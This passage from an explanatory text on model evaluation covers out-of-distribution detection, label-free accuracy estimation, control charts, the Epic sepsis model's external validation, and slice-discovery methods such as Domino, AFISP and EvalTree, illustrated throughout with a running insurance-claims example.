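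Sun and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of small photographs and tested a distance score on five other collections of images. The score missed 29% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for an older method that assumes the examples of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. When they trained the network to place images of the same class close together, the average fell to 11%. With this training, the score missed about 2% of photographs of house numbers but 39% of images from a collection that resembles the training photographs but shows other subjects. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that distance scores work well on very unfamiliar inputs but less well on nearly familiar ones.

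*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that these scores measure whether an input looks unusual to the network, which may not be the same as whether it comes from a new source. A network learns to represent what its task requires. If the fraud model uses only the receipts, it may represent a Welsh claim and an English one similarly when their receipts are similar.

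Even a perfect measure of how unusual an input is would miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. Suppose a regular customer types an ordinary claim that lists a repair cost and, lower down, a refund. Its distance is 0.12, so it passes, but the model overlooks the refund and the summary is wrong. Another customer types a claim in capitals on hotel notepaper. Its distance is 0.71, so the detector flags it, but the summary has no errors. Over the insurer's 10,000 claims, a detector that flagged every handwritten claim and no typed ones would have a hit rate of only 40%.

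*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, treats detecting wrong answers on familiar data as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar data. An overseer's queue contains both unfamiliar claims and familiar ones that the model gets wrong, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that evaluations still largely measure the two tasks separately. Before the insurer uses distance to choose which claims to check, it should use claims it has already checked to measure how often distance catches errors and how often it raises false alarms, rather than rely on a published figure for detecting unusual images.

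### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Checking answers is slow, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. It uses old data with known answers to set a threshold, chosen so that the share of answers with probabilities below it equals the share that are wrong. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of answers with probabilities below that same threshold.

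Suppose ten checked claims have confidences of 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 86, 81, 74, 66 and 58%, and the model was wrong on the ones at 90% and 58%. Two of the ten answers are wrong, so two should lie below the threshold, and 70% will do. Ten new claims have confidences of 98, 93, 88, 79, 72, 69, 64, 61, 55 and 52%. Five are below 70%, so the estimated error rate is 50%. The average confidence on the new claims is 73%, which would suggest an error rate of only 27%. (A real estimate would need hundreds of claims.)

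The method estimates how many answers are wrong but doesn't identify which ones. Among the old claims, the answer at 66% was right and the one at 90% was wrong, and the two mistakes cancel out in the count. The estimate is good only if such mistakes also cancel out in the new data.

On newly collected versions of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the best variant of the method missed the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The method did much worse when a familiar class contained unfamiliar members, such as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. Garg and colleagues report an average error of 18 points on one such collection. An insurer most needs the estimate in these unfamiliar cases, yet a model estimated to be 85% accurate might then be only 67% accurate.

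*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement between predictions can also mislead, because it can rise even while the predictions are consistently wrong. It proposes combining the model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and reports that this generally improves estimates of performance. The foundation model helps to the extent that it doesn't share the first model's gaps.

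### A test for whether accuracy has fallen too far

Often the insurer needs to know only whether the model does worse on new claims by more than an acceptable margin m, not the model's exact accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test to answer this question.

They compute twelve signals from the model's output for each input, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two scores. A logistic regression, fitted on a separate set of labelled examples, converts the signals into a probability that the answer is correct. This regression is a simple assessor, a second model that predicts whether the first will succeed. Averaging its probabilities gives an estimated accuracy for the test data and another for the new data. A one-sided Welch's t-test then compares the two averages:

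t = (new average − test average + m) ÷ √(s²new ÷ n_new + s²test ÷ n_test)

Here s is the standard deviation of the probabilities and n is the number of inputs. The test assumes that the model is worse by more than m, and rejects that assumption only if t is large. The output is "suitable" if the p-value is at most 0.05, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Suppose the averages are 90% on the test data and 89% on new claims, both standard deviations are 0.20, and m is 3 points. With 1,000 claims in each set, t is 0.02 ÷ 0.0089, or 2.2, and p is about 0.013, so the result is "suitable". With the same averages but only 200 claims in each set, t is 1.0 and p is 0.16, so the result is "inconclusive". An inconclusive result doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, because the sample may be too small.

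Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials, with m set to zero, on satellite images that a model had to sort by land use. The filter approved none of the roughly 8,400 trials in which accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the new images than on the test images. It wrongly approved a few in which accuracy fell by less. When accuracy rose by 0 to 3 points, it often returned "inconclusive", although the model was suitable.

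The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the assessor's calibration errors on the test data and the new data are small and known, and finding the error on the new data requires labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample from time to time and correcting the margin. If the assessor overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and 5 points on the new data, a margin of 3 points becomes 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so the new data must have an estimated accuracy at least 1 point higher than the test data.

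### Changes that leave the inputs looking the same

Neither method can detect that the garage has a new owner. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims include the garage's invoices, and the fraud model marks them all as genuine with 98% confidence. It used to be right about these claims and is now wrong about all of them, so its accuracy has fallen by 5 points. But the invoices look the same as before, so the model's outputs are the same. The share of answers below Garg's threshold and Pouget's twelve signals are therefore unchanged, and the filter approves the model. A larger sample would only make this wrong approval more certain.

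A better formula wouldn't solve this. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one can identify accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine the relation between input and correct answer. If that relation can change freely, the same inputs are consistent with any accuracy. Pouget and colleagues likewise limit their filter to shifts in the inputs. Revealing the garage takes an investigator who visits it or a labelled sample that happens to include its invoices.

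### Watching for change with a control chart

The insurer can take such samples regularly and plot the results on a control chart, a tool that the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. Suppose it draws 200 summaries at random every week and compares each with the original claim. The centre line of the chart is the usual error rate p, here 3%, and the upper limit lies three standard deviations above it:

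upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) = 0.066

That is 13.2 errors in 200, so 14 or more in a week count as an alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in six years. If the flood raises the error rate to 7%, each weekly sample has a 54% chance of raising the alarm, and the average wait is about two weeks. A rise to 5% takes nearly eight weeks to detect on average. The insurer can shorten the wait by checking more claims, which takes more work, or by lowering the limit, which causes more false alarms.

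The sample must be random. If handlers check only the summaries that look suspicious, the chart will reflect changes in what they find suspicious as well as changes in the model. A single chart for all claims can also hide a rise in errors among the handwritten ones, which are only a tenth of the total.

Because the chart uses correct answers, it can detect a changed relation as well as a changed mix of inputs. But those answers can arrive late, since a fraud investigation may take months. In the meantime, the insurer can chart things that need no answers, such as the share of handwritten claims or the average confidence, though these would miss the garage. It could also run the suitability filter every week, but Pouget and colleagues note that continuous use requires a correction for repeated testing.

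### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American hospital software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model on data from three health care organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three health systems whose data Epic used to develop it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

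The new site doesn't explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. His team used a definition closer to that of public health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's complaint that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the model for their own patients.

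*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much timing matters by scoring the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with all predictions up to discharge, and 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only those made before any sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from detecting that doctors had already begun to act, which does not help the doctors.

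In 2022 Epic released a revised model that used a consensus definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Across the four systems, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. These ranges are better evidence that performance depends on the site than the original gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, because all four systems used the same definition of sepsis.

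The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Even with a threshold set for each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. All four health systems had first tuned the new model on local data, so the results don't show how it performs in a hospital that skips this step.

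A model in use can also change the data used to judge it. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as a sepsis case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a case that the model predicted correctly. Sepsis rates at all four sites were in line with historical ones, which makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out. A control chart based on these labels would have the same problem.

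By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

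## Finding subgroups of cases where a model does worse

The insurer could measure the model's performance on handwritten claims separately because somebody had thought of handwriting and could tell which claims were handwritten. Often nobody has thought of or recorded the feature that makes certain cases hard.

A slice is a group of cases that share a feature people can describe, whether or not the model does badly on them. The model does badly on the cases in a weak region, but those cases may have no such feature in common. Developers mostly look for slices that are also weak regions, because people such as claims handlers can act on a description.

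Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, count a slice as underperforming if the model's accuracy on it falls short of its accuracy on the other cases by more than a margin ε:

accuracy(slice) < accuracy(other cases) − ε

For the models they trained, they set ε at 10 percentage points. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare the slice with all cases, including its own, and use a margin τ of 20 points:

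accuracy(all cases) − accuracy(slice) > τ

If a slice makes up a share s of all cases, the gap between its score and the overall average is (1 − s) times the gap between its score and that of the remaining cases. The insurer's model scores 10 points lower on handwritten claims than on typed ones. Handwritten claims are normally a tenth of the total, so their score is 9 points below the average. After the flood, half the claims are handwritten, and their score is only 5 points below the average, though still 10 points below that of typed claims. An insurer that flagged only slices more than 8 points below the average would therefore stop flagging handwritten claims after the flood, even though most of the model's errors would then be on those claims.

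### Slices that people name in advance

In a disaggregated evaluation, the tester lists slices and measures performance on each one separately. A famous example is the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial recognition models sold by leading technology companies. As Johnson and colleagues recount, the models were significantly less accurate at classifying the faces of women with darker skin. Campaigners used the finding, and it led to fundamental changes in how people assemble face datasets.

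The audit combined gender with skin type, because checking each separately can hide a weakness. Suppose a system misclassifies 30 of 100 darker-skinned women and 2 of 100 people in each of the other three groups. The error rate is 16% for women overall and 16% for darker-skinned people overall, so an audit by gender alone or skin type alone would miss the 30% error rate for darker-skinned women.

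### Slices that nobody labelled

Medical image datasets often record only whether a patient has a disease, but one disease label can cover cases that a doctor would treat very differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of this kind that affect a model's performance.

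Their clearest case is a model for finding collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Labelling the test images by hand confirmed the pattern. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Its precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

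The model did better on patients whose collapsed lung had already been treated with a drain. Drains were visible in 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, so these patients dominated the overall figure. But they needed the model least, because they already had a diagnosis and were usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

The same paper examines a model for detecting hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is also likely to miss. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they barely affected the average.

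Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the types of hip fracture on which the model did worse by having a specialist define and label subclasses. That works only for subclasses the specialist thinks of. Reviewing mistakes, as the radiologist did with the chest X-rays, doesn't require a list of subclasses, but a reviewer may overlook a pattern, especially a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping images of collapsed lungs automatically, by applying k-means, a standard clustering method, to the model's internal representations of them. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On X-rays of bones, though, the two clusters had similar shares of images with metal implants (29% and 26%), even though the model did much better on implants than on other abnormalities.

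### Domino

Slice discovery is the attempt to find underperforming slices automatically in data such as images, where no column in a table defines the groups. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs a set of cases with known right answers and the model's outputs for them. It doesn't need access to the inside of the model. It works in three steps:

1. Embed each case with a network trained on pairs of images and texts, such as CLIP. A photograph of a snowy road and the phrase "snowy road" then get similar lists of numbers.
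2. Cluster the cases by content and error together, so that the members of a cluster look alike and the model treats them alike.
3. Describe each cluster. Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average for their most common class, so that the description of a cluster of birds isn't simply "bird". It then picks the phrase, out of thousands, whose embedding fits the result best.

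In the second step, Domino fits a mixture model, which assigns each case to clusters by probability. The probability that a case belongs to cluster j is proportional to

P(j) × P(content | j) × [P(right answer | j) × P(model's answer | j)]^γ

The number γ sets how much the model's errors count in the clustering. Suppose the insurer's fraud model marks a genuine claim as fraudulent, and the claim could belong to either of two clusters of equal size. The claim's content is three times as likely in cluster A as in cluster B. In both clusters 90% of claims are genuine, but the model marks 10% of the claims in A as fraudulent and 90% of those in B. If γ is 0, only content counts, and the claim has a 75% probability of belonging to A. If γ is 1, the odds of A to B are 3 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, so the claim has a 75% probability of belonging to B. If γ is very large, the clusters would group claims by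 type of error, and claims in the same cluster might have nothing else in common.

Nobody knows all the groups of cases on which a real model does worse, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a known group of this kind, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings, the group was rare in the training data. In others, many of its labels were wrong. In others still, a misleading feature usually accompanied the right answer, as chest drains often do in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

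Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% of the settings with rare groups, 39% of those with wrong labels and 41% of those with misleading features.

Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though each setting was known to contain a slice that people had a word for. An insurer that runs such a method and finds nothing learns little about whether its model has weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that the tool could give developers a false sense of security.

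The choice of embedding made a large difference. On photographs, embeddings from an independent network beat the tested model's own representation by nearly 15 points. The score was the share of the ten cases most strongly assigned to a discovered slice that belonged to the planted one. The gap was much smaller for misleading features. A model that relies on drains has to represent them, which may be why k-means on the model's own representation worked for collapsed lungs.

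### Measuring whether a slice holds together

Planted slices come from existing labels, so a test based on them can't give credit for a real pattern that nobody labelled. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of coherence that needs no slice labels. They link each case to its k nearest neighbours among the embeddings and then count the links inside a slice:

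compactness = links between members ÷ number of members

Five claims with ten links between them have a compactness of 2, while five scattered claims with one link have a compactness of 0.2. The idea is that similar cases form a curved surface (a manifold) in the space of embeddings, and that following links from neighbour to neighbour captures the shape of this surface better than measuring straight-line distance does.

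Their discovery method chooses a subset of cases, up to a fixed size, that maximizes the total error plus λ times the number of links within the subset, where λ sets the importance of coherence. Because the method uses the size of each error, it also suits tasks other than classification. They compared it with Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on planted slices. The table gives the share of the top ten cases that belonged to the planted slice.

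| Method | Misleading feature | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Manifold compactness | 47% | 61% | 61% |

The new method also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence for it because no other method maximises compactness. Compactness also depends on the embedding, so ten near-copies of one photograph would score well without revealing anything general. The figures in the table are more convincing because they use labels the method never had.

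### Subgroups of patients

Hospital records already have columns such as age and diagnosis, so the difficulty in finding subgroups is the number of possible combinations. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) present a method for such data, called AFISP, in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. They tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The model imitates an alert system that 19 hospitals have used, so the results don't describe the original system.

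AFISP first finds the subset of the data on which the model's expected error is highest. The user chooses the subset's size, as a fraction of the patients, and the features used to define it (91 in this case). The model's AUROC was 0.986 on all 60,998 hospital stays and 0.919 on the worst 5%. If the AUROC had barely fallen as the subset shrank, that would have suggested that no combination of the 91 features defined a group on which the model did detectably worse.

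A second algorithm then learns simple rules, each using up to three features, that separate patients in the worst subset from everybody else. From the worst 10% of stays, where the AUROC was below that of a simpler comparison model (0.944), AFISP produced 13 subgroups. The subgroup with the lowest AUROC (0.81) was 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 were defined by combinations of features, so an audit of one feature at a time would have missed them.

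Part of the drop in AUROC from 0.986 to 0.81 may come from the patients in the subgroup being more alike, rather than from a fault in the model. In the whole hospital, many comparisons are between a very sick patient and a fairly healthy one, and the model ranks those pairs easily. Patients who all have anaemia and lung disease are more alike, so almost any model would have a lower AUROC on them. But when Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more patients from the group where it did worst, its AUROC there rose considerably, which shows that the original model had been doing worse than it could.

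SliceFinder, an alternative to AFISP, tests every combination of up to two features. In a comparison of the two, it searched 34,716 combinations and returned 748 where the model did worse, including all 13 that AFISP found. Many of the 748 described nearly the same patients. In 50 simulated datasets with one planted subgroup each, SliceFinder found the subgroup 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. An exhaustive search is safer when there are few features and somebody has time to read the results. AFISP scales better, but it returns only a representative sample of the groups where the model does worse.

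### Weak skills in language models

The natural way to group questions in a test for a language model is often by the skills they require. On MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, the language model GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems involving counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% of those involving geometry with trigonometry. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and presents a method for finding such differences in any test.

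EvalTree uses a language model to name the skill that each test item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content. It embeds these descriptions, splits them into clusters, and keeps splitting the clusters until each holds a single item. A language model then names each branch by summarising the branches below it. The tree might divide mathematics into algebra and geometry, and algebra into basic operations and abstract algebra. EvalTree groups items by the kind of skill they need but, unlike an ability profile, doesn't rate how much of it they need.

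EvalTree then uses a binomial test at each node (branching point) of the tree to check whether the model's accuracy on the items under that node is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 60%, a node with 50 items is weak at the 5% level if the model gets 23 or fewer right. EvalTree reports a weak node only if all of its sufficiently large branches are weak too. If the model fails at abstract algebra but does basic operations well, the report should list abstract algebra, not algebra as a whole.

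Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. In TextDiff, a language model compares samples of failures and successes and describes how they differ. QualEval sorts the items into a flat list of skills. On MATH and on a set of real chatbot conversations, models scored lowest on new items that tested the weaknesses found with EvalTree. In simulated results with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree's list also matched the planted ones better than either other method's list at most list lengths. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

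In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was trained on problems generated to target the weaknesses that EvalTree had found in it. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of general mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were real, because targeting imaginary ones would hardly have helped more than general practice.

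Weak nodes can also reveal a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a node about ethical and inclusive communication at which GPT-4 ranked below far weaker models. The node contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Someone should read the failed items before concluding that the model lacks a skill.

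### How many weak slices are luck

Suppose the insurer finds that the model made 6 errors in 50 claims about caravans, or 12%, four times the average of 3%. Fifty claims are a small sample, and the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases, is

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

The interval for the caravans runs from about 6% to 24%. With 60 errors in 500 claims, the error rate would still be 12%, but the interval would run from 9% to 15%.

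Even the lower end, 6%, is above the average. If caravans were the only slice the insurer had looked at, this would be fairly strong evidence, since 6 or more errors in 50 have a probability of only 0.4% when the true rate is 3%. But slice discovery looks at many slices. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about 5% of slices that are not weak. If the insurer tests 200 slices and none is weak, it should expect about ten false findings. (With slices of 50 claims the number would be nearer three, because error counts are whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%.)

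A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 200 slices has to pass at the 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. It also raises the cut-off from 5 errors in 50 to 8, so the caravans no longer qualify. The correction would miss about three out of four slices with a true error rate of 12%, because they would have fewer than 8 errors.

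The insurer can avoid most of this loss by collecting new cases. It could use the first batch of claims to choose the ten most suspicious slices and then check 200 new claims from each. With only ten tests, the cut-off is 14 errors in 200, and a slice with a true error rate of 12% reaches that cut-off about 99% of the time.

Testing a cluster on fresh cases also removes a bias that correcting for the number of tests does not. Domino forms its clusters partly from the errors, so their members will have a high error rate even if the errors are scattered at random, and a high rate on those same cases is not evidence of a real weakness. EvalTree avoids this bias by building its tree from the items alone and using the scores only afterwards. However, it doesn't correct for the number of nodes it tests, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for that when they choose the threshold. AFISP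 applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, and drops subgroups where the difference is small.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A discovered slice of images is of little use until someone describes what the images have in common, and that description needs to be correct. If a car maker concludes that its model misses stop signs in snow, it may delay sales in snowy regions or pay for more winter photographs. If the model in fact recognizes stop signs well in snow, either step wastes money.

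Johnson and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 slices in which it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot supplied 20 slices each, and the other 20 were random samples of the model's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each looked at the top 20 images of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they wrote down a group of images on which they thought the model did worse.

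To check each hypothesis, the researchers then looked for up to 40 images that fitted its description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
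| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's slices clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot's slices and random mistakes was not statistically significant. About half the conclusions people drew from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. Slices from both methods were easier to describe than random mistakes.

How easily a slice could be described was a poor guide to whether the hypothesis about it was correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot together, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. A description can therefore fit most of the images in a slice and still name a group on which the model does well.

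This happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose the insurer has 400 claims about boats, and the model gets 12 of them wrong, or 3%, its average error rate. A discovery method returns a slice of 15 boat claims that contains 10 of the errors. A handler who reads the slice sees that every claim is about a boat and most of the summaries are wrong, so she decides to distrust summaries about boats. She hasn't seen the other 385 boat claims, of which the model got 383 right.

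People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. One slice they all agreed on, for example, showed broccoli on pizza.

The study was small, and its participants knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of the photographs. A radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. Some of the verdicts are also uncertain, because the researchers accepted as few as 15 images for a check. If the model detects the object in 8 of 15, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 30% to 75%. But this noise can't easily explain why Domino's slices led to twice as many correct conclusions as random mistakes did.

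### Checking the whole group

The boat mistake would disappear if the handler could see every claim about boats. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, offer a way to collect groups of cases like this, and cite the study by Johnson and colleagues as a reason for doing so. Their tool, SemSlicer, takes a description that somebody has already written, turns it into a question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims, and has a language model answer it for every text in the dataset. Searching for keywords would miss many of the relevant texts. The word "location" found only 6% of the hotel reviews about location.

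The tool works best when a stronger language model first answers the question for eight examples, which a smaller, cheaper model then uses as a guide for labelling the rest. Labelling 6,000 online comments this way took about 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70 per slice. Yang and colleagues estimate that paying people to do it would have cost $432.

SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices, or subgroups of the data, whose members were already known. The model being evaluated did significantly worse on seven of these than on the dataset as a whole. It also did significantly worse on SemSlicer's versions of all seven, and there was one false alarm among the other 19.

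It achieved this although its labels were far from perfect. Mistaken labels mix ordinary cases into a weak slice, which tends to make the slice look less weak than it is. For example, a model might have an error rate of 12% on a slice and 2% elsewhere. If only 60% of the cases the tool collects belong to the slice, the measured rate is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%. That is still clearly above the average if the slice is large enough, but in a small slice random variation could easily hide the difference.

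Semantic slicing needs someone to supply a description, so it doesn't replace discovery. The results can also show that the description was wrong. In a trial with a single researcher, the tool collected texts related to gender, but many of them merely contained words like "she". The researcher then realised that the texts of interest were about imbalances of power, and the tool produced new slices in seven minutes. A sensible order for the insurer would be to use a discovery method to find candidate slices, have two or three handlers describe each one independently, collect all the claims that fit each description and measure the error rate on those.

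### Weak groups without a description in words

Some groups of cases where a model does worse may have no feature that a person would notice. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that embeddings are the wrong place to look for these groups. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that don't matter for its task, such as those between scanners, but those differences may cause some of its errors.

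They therefore grouped chest X-rays by how the image's energy is spread across frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail and noise. The model's AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size with the same share of diseased patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. The pattern held for three types of network. The model often had a lower AUROC on images with very unusual frequency profiles than on the rest, but for some diseases and hospitals it had a higher one, so an unusual profile alone isn't enough to tell whether the model does better or worse. The researchers work for a company, and the paper is still under review.

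Before the model runs, a program can compute an image's frequency profile, which a radiologist can't see, and send the image to a person. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a post about a study of heart patients, presents another way to flag cases without describing them. The researchers built a second risk model from the same data as an established risk score and ranked patients by how much the two disagreed. For the 1% with the most disagreement, the established score was close to random guessing. A doctor who sees such a flag can decide not to rely on the score, even without knowing what is unusual about the patient.

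*Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method called CAPRA for finding subgroups that matter in practice when medical datasets lack the records needed to define groups. Missing patients are a bigger obstacle than missing records. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that AFISP can't discover that a model does very badly on patients with HIV if the evaluation data include none. Likewise, the insurer would have to collect or generate claims in Welsh before any of these methods could find a weakness in how the model handles them.

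## Searching for failures that the test data do not contain

A test set can't reveal a weakness on claims it doesn't contain, and even a random sample can miss rare ones. If one claim in 1,000 were in Welsh, a random sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none (0.999^500), and the model's result on a single Welsh claim would be weak evidence of how it handles others.

The insurer can write its own cases instead. Suppose an employee writes 20 claims in Welsh and the model gets 8 of them wrong. The insurer knows that the model can fail on Welsh, but not how often it will fail in use. The error rate in use is the average of 1 − p(x) over the inputs that customers send, where p(x) is the chance that the model gets input x right. An invented case gives evidence about p(x) for one x, but not about how often customers send that x.

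### The search loop

In an adaptive search, earlier results determine which cases to try next:

1. Propose some cases.
2. Run the model on them.
3. Grade the outputs.
4. Propose more cases like the ones that failed, and repeat.
5. Summarise what the failures have in common.

In AdaTest, a system that Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, a language model proposes tests and a person guides the search. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a successor, AdaTest++, and gives an example in which an auditor tests a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. The auditor worked down a tree of topics from "Profession" to "Sanitation work", where the program failed four of six tests because it treated the jobs themselves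 as negative. AdaTest++ also lets the auditor answer "Not sure" when grading a test.

Newer systems leave every step to language models. This makes the search cheap, but the results then depend on an automatic grader.

### One model examining another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short computer program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It can revise the task after seeing how the subject does. A language model then compares the task with its five nearest neighbours in an archive and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new". Tasks that pass go into the archive with a record of whether the subject succeeded.

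When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about $450, or 34 cents per task. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search was far from exhausted. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, including many kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. The results of a search therefore depend a good deal on which model does the searching.

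People judged 92.2% of a sample of GPT-4o's tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic grades agreed fairly well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines precision and hit rate, and 1 is perfect). The grader accepted wrong answers somewhat more often than it rejected right ones, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks, so the search probably missed some failures there.

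Even a published failure can be debatable. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place. Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to follow simple instructions, but a case-sensitive program that carried out the steps in order would also leave "Dog" in place, because by the third step the sentence no longer contains "dog".

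### Following errors through Wikipedia

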